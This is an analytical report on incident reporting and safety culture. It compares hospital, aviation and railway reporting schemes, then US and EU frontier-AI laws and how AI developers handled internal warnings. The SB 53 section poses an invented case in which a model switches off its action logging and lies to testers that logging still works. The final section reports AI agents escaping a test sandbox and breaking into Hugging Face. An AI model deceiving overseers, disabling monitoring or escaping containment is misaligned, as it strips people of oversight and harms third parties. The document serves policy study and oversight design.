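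Reports rose from just over 200,000 in 2018 to more than 400,000 in 2023. But the whole increase came from batch reports, in which staff tally common events and submit them together, while the number of individual reports fell. The total is therefore a poor measure of whether staff became more open.

Health workers' organisations reacted angrily. The Danish Nurses' Association thought the plan would set the country back 20 years, according to Euractiv's *Copenhagen's plan to end patient safety incident reporting system condemned as backward* (2024). The Danish Society for Patient Safety, now known as PS!, objected mainly to losing the protection from sanctions. PS! (2024) argued that people report because they have this protection, and doubted that hospitals could lawfully run local systems without the national law. These organisations had helped to create the system, so their support is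 unsurprising. But nurses and doctors were defending a legal duty that applied to them personally, which suggests that they valued the protection more than they minded the obligation.

The government gave way that October and agreed to transfer the database to the regions, which run Danish hospitals. Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's later bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven* (2025), made the transfer on 1 May 2025 and left unchanged both the duty to report and the protection for people who report. The claim that the safety culture could be sustained without them remains untested.

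### How much harm American hospitals record

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has directly measured how much patient harm hospitals' own reporting systems record. Reviewers examined the records of a sample of patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and identified those harmed by their care. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether each event was in their reporting systems.

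In 2012 the inspector general reported that hospitals had missed 86 per cent of the events. All the hospitals had a reporting system, but staff saw no need to report roughly six in ten of the events. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported, but they did not report these. Of the 40 events in the sample that reached a reporting system, hospitals investigated 28 and changed their policies after five.

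The figure had improved by the next report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025. The sample covered 299 events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. The data were nearly seven years old at publication, and hospitals may have changed since 2018.

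Hospitals recorded 14 per cent of harm events in the first study and 51 per cent in the second, but the proportion of patients harmed fell only from slightly more than one in four in 2008 to one in four in 2018. Sicker patients or more thorough reviewers in the second study could have hidden some improvement. Even so, reporting can rise sharply without a clear fall in harm.

The most common reason for missing an event, accounting for 46 per cent of missed events, was that staff did not regard it as harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. In other cases, hospitals said they did not normally record events of that kind. A nurse who has seen many patients become confused after a sedative may consider the confusion an ordinary side effect, much as NASA's engineers came to regard damaged O-rings as normal. Protection from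 punishment would not make her report it. But fear may have played a larger part than the hospitals' answers indicate, because they had little incentive to admit that staff were afraid.

The inspector general also reported in September 2025 that nursing homes had failed to report 43 per cent of falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital, according to *Adverse Events*, HHS OIG's list of its work. Neither fear nor ignorance of the rules would explain this well. An injury such as a broken hip is hard to overlook, but nursing homes report these falls in assessments that feed into public quality ratings, so a home that reports them honestly looks worse than one that does not.

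Medicare and many US states require hospitals to report certain kinds of harm, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals passed on few of the events they recorded. Under a separate programme, created by a 2005 law, hospitals can voluntarily share safety information with outside bodies called patient safety organisations, and courts generally cannot use it against them. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that this programme, too, had fallen short in spreading lessons nationally. Denmark's compulsory scheme had the same weakness, so neither compulsion nor its absence seems to be the main cause.

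### Mid Staffordshire and the duty of candour

England introduced its duty of candour after a scandal in which managers failed to act on dangers that staff had reported. Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital went without adequate food, water, pain relief and help to reach the toilet. A public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis reported in 2013 that the hospital's board had not listened enough to patients and staff or corrected the problems they raised. Managers had put waiting-time targets, balanced budgets and an application for greater independence ahead of care.

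Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, filed about 100 incident reports. She told the inquiry that senior nurses had told staff to falsify waiting times and that colleagues had threatened her after she complained. Her hospital had a reporting system and she used it, so the failure was in how others responded to her reports and treated her.

Francis wanted to make it a crime for health workers to mislead patients or regulators about serious incidents. The government instead placed a duty on organisations. Since November 2014, hospitals have had to be open with patients after an incident that appears to have caused moderate harm or worse, or could still do so. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of insulin and he spends two days in intensive care, the hospital must tell him or his family what happened as soon as it reasonably can. It must also apologise, explain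 what it will investigate and confirm all this in writing. The duty does not apply if a nurse notices the error before giving the insulin.

This duty gives information to the patient, who has the strongest interest in it. A patient can complain, sue or contact a newspaper, whereas a regulator may file a report without acting on it. But the duty does not itself require the hospital to prevent the next overdose, and the penalties are small. In the first criminal prosecution, in 2020, a court fined the hospital trust in Plymouth £1,600 and ordered it to pay nearly £11,000 in costs. The duty also depends on staff classifying harm as moderate, which gives a hospital a reason to classify it as low.

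Ten years after the duty began, the Department of Health and Social Care published *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024). Only 40 per cent of respondents thought people clearly understood the purpose of the duty. More than half thought staff did not understand it well enough, according to Altea Insurance's *Duty of candour still fit for purpose*. The law firm Browne Jacobson's summary, *Key findings call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour*, reports comments that the duty had become a tick-box exercise in which staff went through the motions without compassion. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan would have predicted. However, the review received only 261 responses, from people who chose to take part, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

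In 2015 a second review by Francis, which drew on larger staff surveys, found that more than 30 per cent of staff who had raised a concern felt unsafe afterwards. Among those who had never raised one, 18 per cent gave a lack of trust in the system as a reason, and 15 per cent feared victimisation. English hospitals then appointed "Freedom to Speak Up guardians", employees whom colleagues can approach with concerns outside the normal chain of command.

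Staff took about 20,000 cases to the guardians in 2021–22 and about 32,000 in 2023–24, but safety climate did not visibly improve. Answers to the annual survey of health service staff, which more than 600,000 people complete, hardly changed over the same period. About three in five felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, and only about half were confident that their organisation would act on their concerns. The surveys cannot rule out that confidence would have fallen without the guardians, because hospitals were under severe strain at the time.

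Parliament has since considered a much wider duty in the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, introduced in September 2025. The bill would require public officials to be candid with inquiries and make it a crime to seriously mislead the public. Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people died and police blamed the fans. In January 2026 the government postponed further Commons debate because of a dispute over how the duty should apply to the intelligence services. The bill is closer to Francis's original idea of holding individuals criminally responsible. It may deter officials from lying once an inquiry begins, but it would not have made managers at Stafford read Donnelly's reports.

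### Confidential reporting by pilots

Incident reporting in American aviation began with the problem of trust. In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same ridge. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

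The FAA opened a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power over them, took over the following year and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send in reports. NASA's analysts can telephone them for more detail before removing anything that could identify them and returning the part of the form with their name on it.

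The FAA also gives pilots an incentive to report. If a pilot climbs through her assigned altitude by mistake and files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine her or suspend her licence, even if it discovers the error by another route. It can still record a violation in that case. She loses this protection if she acted deliberately, committed a crime, had an accident or had broken the rules in the previous five years. The scheme turns the idea of a just culture into specific rules that a pilot can check before she reports.

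NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives about 100,000 reports a year. It alerts the FAA, airlines and manufacturers to urgent hazards but cannot order anyone to correct them. It also publishes a monthly newsletter in which pilots can read about one another's mistakes. Some pilots may file mainly to protect their licences, and the reports cannot show how common an error is because nobody knows how many errors go unreported. The scheme shows that people will report their own errors in large numbers when the recipient has no power to punish them, but it does not show that their managers will listen, and it does not measure whether an airline's culture has changed.

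### Close calls on the railways

A railway version of the scheme added local correction of problems, and its evaluators studied relations between workers and managers as well as accidents. From 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates American railways, piloted a confidential close-call reporting system at sites on four railways. The industry had long relied mainly on discipline to maintain safety, and workers who broke a rule expected a formal hearing and possibly dismissal.

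Suppose a driver moves a train over points set the wrong way. Nothing derails, but the points may be damaged and could derail the next train. Under the scheme, he reports the mistake to a neutral government body, which interviews him and removes his name from the report. If the event falls within the agreed rules, neither the railway nor the regulator will punish him. The report then goes to a review team at his site, with members from the unions, management and the regulator. They look for causes, such as poor lighting or a confusing radio instruction, and recommend a correction to local managers.

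After more than two years, evaluators found that one site was moving about 31 per cent more railway cars between incidents than before, or roughly 24 per cent fewer incidents per car moved. They also found better relations between labour and management and less use of discipline. This makes it less likely that staff were merely hiding incidents, since they would then have had little reason to become less suspicious of their managers.

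The result still calls for caution because it comes from one site whose managers and unions had volunteered, and a site where both were willing to cooperate may already have been improving. Traffic also fell during the 2008–09 recession, which could have made busy yards safer. The regulator sponsored the evaluation of its own scheme. The evaluation cannot separate the effects of confidentiality, immunity, joint review and the repairs, because the site introduced them together.

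The pilots also showed that voluntary schemes have a weakness, since companies can decline to join. Amtrak and several commuter railways continued, but the largest freight railways stayed out for years, partly because they wanted to keep the right to discipline some workers who used the scheme. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, they promised to join. Norfolk Southern, which had operated the train, was the first to begin, with a trial for about 1,000 employees in 2024.

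### Which features go with trust

| Scheme | Must individuals report? | Protection for the reporter | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | Yes | No punishment as a result of the report | The hospital's owner must analyse the report and act on it |
| English duty of candour | No, the hospital must inform the patient | None in the duty itself | The patient receives an explanation and an apology |
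| American aviation | No | NASA removes names, and the FAA usually waives penalties | NASA issues warnings but cannot order corrections |
| American railway pilots | No | No discipline for events within the agreed rules | A joint team recommends corrections to local managers |

Protecting reporters from sanctions seems close to indispensable. Pilots avoided the FAA's scheme but used NASA's, and Danish health workers fought to keep their protection. But protection alone does not produce reports. Few Danish staff feared sanctions, yet almost none of the events in the emergency department reached the database.

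Feedback and visible correction probably explain much of the remaining difference. Danish staff who did not report often doubted that a report would change anything, and English staff are more confident that they can raise a concern safely than that their employer will act on it. The best evidence of improved trust comes from the railway site, where colleagues worked on each report and managers made repairs. This evidence is suggestive at most, because people who already distrust their managers are also more likely to say that reporting is pointless.

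Requiring individuals to report adds less than lawmakers might expect. An employer can seldom prove that a nurse noticed an error and said nothing, so the Danish duty mainly gives staff permission to report. A nurse who reports a senior doctor's mistake can point out that the law required it. Legal duties can achieve more when they apply to organisations, because an inspector can check whether a hospital answered a report or whether a railway joined a scheme. Denmark also required hospital owners to act on reports, but the authorities never enforced this closely enough to ensure that staff who reported heard back.

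The Danish regions could now test the value of feedback fairly cheaply. They could choose half their hospital departments at random, guarantee a reply within a month to everyone who reports an event there, and leave the other departments as they are. After a year, they could survey staff in both groups and compare the reports with patients' charts, which would show whether staff had become more willing to report or had more events to report.

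## What the law requires of AI developers, and what is proposed

AI developers are only starting to learn which reporting schemes their staff trust, while hospitals, airlines and railways have had decades to do so. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York, Illinois and Connecticut have related laws, the European Union has a code of practice, and members of Congress have made several proposals. Most of these require companies to report certain events and to publish how they manage risk. They differ on whether a company must report a worrying test result before anyone is hurt, and whether anyone must then act on it.

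### The argument for making developers report

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argued early on that reporting could strengthen safety culture in AI. They wanted developers to tell governments about their training runs, risk assessments, near misses and any evidence that a model can deceive people. Independent experts would also receive the safety information, as would competitors that contributed information of their own.

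Kolt and colleagues argue that if developers must report the results of safety tests, outsiders can check developers' claims about their models. A company that rushes out a model would then be more likely to be exposed, so less careful companies would spend more on safety and copy the practices of others. Over time, safety work could become an ordinary and uncontroversial part of the business, as Kolt and colleagues think it is in health care and finance. Like Hopkins, they expect practices to change before attitudes do.

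The paper does not test this argument, and health care is a less reassuring example than it sounds, since American hospitals' own systems missed about half of patient harm in the latest federal study. Kolt and colleagues also recognised that requiring companies to disclose test results could discourage some from testing rigorously. They suggested protecting companies from legal liability for what they report, hiding their names from competitors and punishing deliberate misreporting. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover.

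California took a related approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends it as a response to a dilemma. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks what they say. The disclosures should help lawmakers write better rules.

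This aim is more modest than changing a culture, and the law could achieve it even if developers' priorities stayed the same. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their group knew the subject well and had some stake in it, as one writer now works at the state office that receives developers' reports and another works at Anthropic.

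So far California relies more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they report. SB 53 does not give the state's Office of Emergency Services any power to inspect a developer's records or order a test. Resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, by contrast, can read every new entry in the plant's corrective action programme.

### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The table places the main duties on the ladder set out at the start.

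| Type of duty | What SB 53 requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Report harm after the event | Report a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to it, or harm from a catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Report near misses and test results | Report some cases in which a model deceives its developer | All frontier developers |
| File regular risk assessments | Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks of internal use | Large developers |
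| Resolve findings or justify in writing why not | Follow the company's own published safety framework | Large developers |
| Protect staff who escalate a concern | Do not retaliate against certain employees | All frontier developers |
| Protect staff who escalate a concern | Run an anonymous internal channel | Large developers |

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

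The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many near misses. A developer does not have to report that someone stole a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, if nobody has been hurt. It also does not have to report that a model escaped its control for an hour, if the escape injured nobody and involved no deception. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, record when aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, even if no harm results.

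The threshold for catastrophic risk is also high. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

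The duty to follow a published framework is the closest SB 53 comes to a duty to act. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it reviews those decisions and measures before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published such policies. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in 2023, and SB 53 turned these promises into legal obligations. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

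How much the framework requires depends on how the company writes it. If the company promises not to release any model without written approval from a safety board, a manager who goes ahead without that approval breaks the law. But he could legally go ahead after a brief review if the company has promised only that senior leaders will "consider" safety findings. A cautious lawyer would recommend the weaker promise. The company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

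A developer's own staff may use a powerful model long before customers can, so the summaries of risk from internal use cover risks that public reports would miss. The developer normally sends these summaries every three months, but it can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state. The summaries and incident reports are confidential. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that combines information about incidents without naming companies.

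Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also removes the pressure of publicity that seems to have improved safety at American mines. The published frameworks and model reports may provide some of that pressure. The confidential summaries can put pressure on companies only if officials read them and ask questions.

One of the stronger parts of SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law, she may report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If she sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have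 dismissed her anyway.

Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who raised the concern every month on the investigation and any action taken, and show the disclosures to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. The monthly update is sensible because it gives employees the feedback that Danish health workers often lacked.

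A software engineer outside the safety team may not qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections, though California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a violation. SB 53 also requires frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less to report critical safety incidents, but it penalizes only larger developers for failing to do so.

### An invented case under SB 53

Suppose a developer with revenue of $6 billion last year plans to release a new frontier model on 11 March 2027. On 1 March, testers find that in 12 of 100 trials the model switched off the software that logged its actions and then told them the logging still worked. The safety team asks for six weeks to find the cause. The launch manager refuses because the trials took place in an artificial setting and a competitor is about to release its own model.

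Whether the company must report the deception depends first on why the testers ran the trials. SB 53 covers deception meant to subvert a developer's controls or monitoring, but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If the testers set up the trials to see whether the model would deceive them, the company does not have to file an incident report. If they were measuring the model's coding skills and found the tampering by chance, this exception does not apply.

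The company must then make the first decision on whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and two readings are plausible. The safety team could argue that a model that disables its own monitoring is more likely to evade control when it has access to something dangerous. The manager could reply that nothing in a coding test suggests 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

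| Duty under SB 53 | Test designed to find deception | Deception found by chance in a coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the state within 15 days | No | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Report within 24 hours | No | No, because nobody is in imminent danger |
| Publish a summary of the result by release | Yes, if the test was part of a catastrophic-risk assessment under the framework | Yes, on the same condition |
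| Delay the release | Only if the framework requires it | Only if the framework requires it |
| Protect a safety employee who goes to the attorney general | Yes, if she reasonably believes the danger is serious enough | Yes, on the same condition |

There is a good reason to exempt tests designed to find deception. Developers provoke deception in these tests to study it, and a duty to report every instance could make the important reports harder to find or lead companies to run fewer of these tests. But under the exemption, companies do not have to file incident reports on what they find in the tests most likely to reveal deception.

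The published summary could partly make up for this. The company must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so it could hardly claim that the model had never deceived anyone. But it could describe the result in a sentence or two and redact details to protect trade secrets or security, so readers might never learn that the safety team had asked for a delay.

None of these duties applies specifically to the manager's decision to overrule the team. SB 53 does not require him to record the disagreement, explain his reasons or tell the state about it, unless the company's framework does. The law therefore covers the test result better than it covers the manager's decision, which may be where the safety culture failed.

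An employee can therefore tell the attorney general about a dangerous test result even when the company does not have to report it because it does not count as a critical safety incident. But SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only penalties, not a halt to the release. She could also use the anonymous channel, but the board might not see her complaint until the next quarter, after the model had gone on sale.

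### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version copies much of SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident, so it would exempt the same deception test. The biggest difference is the deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

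Without the second part of that rule, a company might postpone its formal determination. In the invented case, if the coding test had revealed a reportable incident on 1 March, the company would have to report it to New York by 4 March, a week before the release, and to California by 16 March, five days after the release. New York's officials could raise questions in the week before the release, but the Act does not give them the power to stop it.

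According to Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under the Act. Developers will pay the office's costs and will have to send summaries of internal risk every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

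RAISE has no whistleblower protection of its own, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, although New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public safety. RAISE also has no equivalent of California's anonymous reporting channel. This is a serious omission, because a 72-hour deadline helps only if somebody tells the company what has happened.

Illinois lawmakers passed their own version, SB 315, in 2026. It includes frameworks and incident reports, as the California and New York laws do, and adds outside audits. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, which neither of the other states requires anyone independent to do. In the invented case, an auditor who read the launch file could discover that a safety board had never approved the release. But if the framework let the manager decide, he could overrule the safety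 team and the company could still pass the audit.

Connecticut's rules concentrate on internal reporting by employees. They help employees raise a concern but do not oblige their superiors to agree. Employees can report findings long before any harm occurs, because they do not have to wait for an event that meets the definition of an incident.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show that they comply through a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must show compliance by other means.

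The code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring companies to act on findings before harm occurs. A company releasing a model normally has to give the EU's AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable under the company's own criteria, it must reduce them before going ahead. In the invented case, the company would have to justify releasing the model despite the deception, whatever the purpose of the test. But each company sets its own criteria, so a lenient one could approve a release that a stricter one would postpone.

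The code's incident reports mostly concern harm that has already happened. A company has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health, property or the environment. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. Such a breach can include a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. In its reports, the company must analyse the cause and include any related pattern of near misses it has found.

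The code also commits companies to "promote a healthy risk culture". Its suggested signs of such a culture include leaders explaining the safety framework to staff, employees being able to challenge decisions, and the people who assess risk having enough independence. They also include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reports leading to appropriate action.

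Investigators looked for much the same things at Millstone and Boeing. But the code lists these as examples and does not set a score that a company must reach. Like Norway's offshore rule, it gives a regulator a reason to ask about culture. The answers will be most useful if the AI Office can also see how managers handled particular warnings.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for the invented company would be $180 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

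### Federal proposals in December 2026

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced with other members in July 2026. It grew out of their earlier draft of nearly 300 pages, the Great American AI Act, which many people criticised for overriding state laws.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require all frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The definition covers any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not someone is hurt, so the stolen model and the hour-long escape would both be reportable. The clause on deception is almost the same as California's, with the same exception for tests designed to produce deception.

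Large developers would also need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their frameworks. The largest would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and handling of risk are good enough. This tier covers companies that over three years had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. It would send its findings to the company and the government at the same time, as the overseer at Millstone did. The verifier could therefore find the invented deception test and the argument over delaying the launch, even though the company did not have to report either as an incident.

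The verifier would have to recommend any corrective action needed to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. These recommendations may turn out to be binding, because the bill refers to "corrective action obligations" and leaves some of the details to later rules. But the bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A company that expected its model to speed up medical research could use this test to justify a considerable danger.

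Unlike the state laws, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then order the suspension. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the company could challenge them in an expedited hearing and in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

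This power would not apply to most disagreements between a safety team and a launch manager, because a model that tampers with its logs in a test may not pose an imminent catastrophe. Even if it did, the Secretary could decline to act. Still, the manager would take the team's warning more seriously knowing that a verifier might read it and refer it to someone who could stop the launch.

The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention protection for employees, although the Great American AI Act had included some, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A separate bill from 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect workers who tell the government or their superiors about a violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. That last category is broad enough to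 include a manager ignoring a test result. The bill would protect the employee who reported the manager, but would not require anyone to correct the problem.

On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties. It also proposes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, so the government could act before anyone was hurt. The sponsors are still drafting the bill and will have to decide whether a company must report a bad test result and what it must do about one.

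Representative Nathaniel Moran has a separate reporting bill, and Anthropic has also drafted legislation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made further proposals on 30 November. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (HPPR, *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews*, 2026). The main AI proposals have sponsors from both parties, so the change in control is more likely to affect their terms than to end the effort to pass them.

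### Objections to the laws and bills

Companies and regulators may not agree on what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report four years after Congress passed it. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is even harder to define, because no AI catastrophe of that size has happened and nobody can calculate the probability with much confidence.

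Regulators could reduce the difficulty by adding triggers that require less judgement. For example, a developer might have to report every case outside a deliberate test in which a model disabled its monitoring, regardless of how dangerous the company thought it was. The company could then no longer avoid reporting a finding by classifying it as unimportant. This would also produce more reports of harmless events, and officials would need enough technical staff to read them. Regulators could test such definitions on the AI incidents of 2026.

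A second weakness is the size of the penalties. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue at which a developer becomes "large". If a six-week delay cost the invented company just 1 per cent of its revenue, it would lose $60 million. As in the earlier calculation of the costs of concealment, a fine of this size gives managers little reason to report a problem that might delay a launch. The FRONTIER Act would count each day as a separate violation, so failing to report for 30 days could cost $30 million. Damage to the company's reputation may matter more than either fine, but only if the concealment becomes public.

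Opponents of state regulation worry more about cost. In a draft federal statute, Dean Ball argues that a growing number of differing state and local rules burdens commerce between states and discourages innovation, particularly at start-ups and in open-source projects. That concern is reasonable if 50 states pass different laws, but so far the main duties apply to a small group of rich companies. California and New York also use nearly identical definitions, and both can accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of their own. The audits and verifiers proposed in Congress would probably cost developers more than the reports states already require.

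The dispute over pre-emption of state law could decide which of these duties survive. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets, but the reference to "new" obligations leaves some doubt about whether it would apply to laws already in force.

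Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, attacked the earlier draft for replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The SAFE AI outline would let states add stronger rules to a federal minimum, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they would have to wait for Congress to correct any weakness in the areas it covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, would limit pre-emption to the specific functions that a federal law takes over, and would not let compliance shield a company from other legal claims.

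A single federal law could still improve reporting, since the FRONTIER Act covers more near misses than SB 53 and would give the government a way to stop a dangerous model. The Act offers less to an engineer whose manager has overruled her. California's protections for employees would probably survive because they fall outside the areas listed in the pre-emption clause, but an engineer in a state without such protections would also need Congress to pass the whistleblower bill.

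## How AI developers have handled their own safety findings

Much of what outsiders know about how AI developers treat internal warnings comes from company statements, press reports and lawsuits that no court has decided. The evidence is therefore weaker than for NASA or BP, where investigators could read internal memos and question witnesses. It is clearest on dates and least clear on who inside a company knew of a danger and decided what to do about it.

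### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, according to the authorities, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. She had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the company not alerting the police about the first account when it was flagged.

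The dispute is over how staff judged the threat and who made the decision. In September 2026, 30 people who were at the school during the shooting filed complaints in a federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police. The plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image, and that Altman approved the decision. In one complaint, they make this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but cannot yet directly prove.

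British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman later that month. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's coverage, the province also claims that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. That claim comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. He said that the investigators report to him and that political and public relations considerations played no role. The remarks NPR published do not directly address whether the investigators recommended calling the police. Emails and testimony could settle that question if the lawsuits against OpenAI go to trial. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first seven, filed in April, arguing that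 British Columbia is a better place to hear them.

In April 2026 OpenAI described its standard for contacting the police as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Under that wording, a credible threat can fail to qualify because the user has named no time or place. Kwon said his teams try to identify warning signs of violence while protecting users' privacy. If a company flagged 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and ten of those users went on to attack someone, reporting every account would send the police to 9,990 people who would not attack anyone. Reporting only the 100 most alarming would spare nearly all of them but might miss half the attackers.

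The Tumbler Ridge case differs from a warning about a model's own dangers. The investigators had learned something about a customer, who had a claim to privacy, and calling the police would not have delayed any product. An engineer who reports that a model evades its controls could postpone a launch. The two kinds of warning overlap here, because some plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding the attack through ChatGPT's responses. But even if every allegation about the decision not to call the police is true, the case mainly concerns whether OpenAI's leaders listened to their own specialists, and is weaker evidence of how the company weighs safety against its schedule.

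### Who knew about the 2026 breaches, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks so that it could measure the models' capabilities. The dates below come from Mission Local's reporting, OpenAI's technical report and Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

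| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
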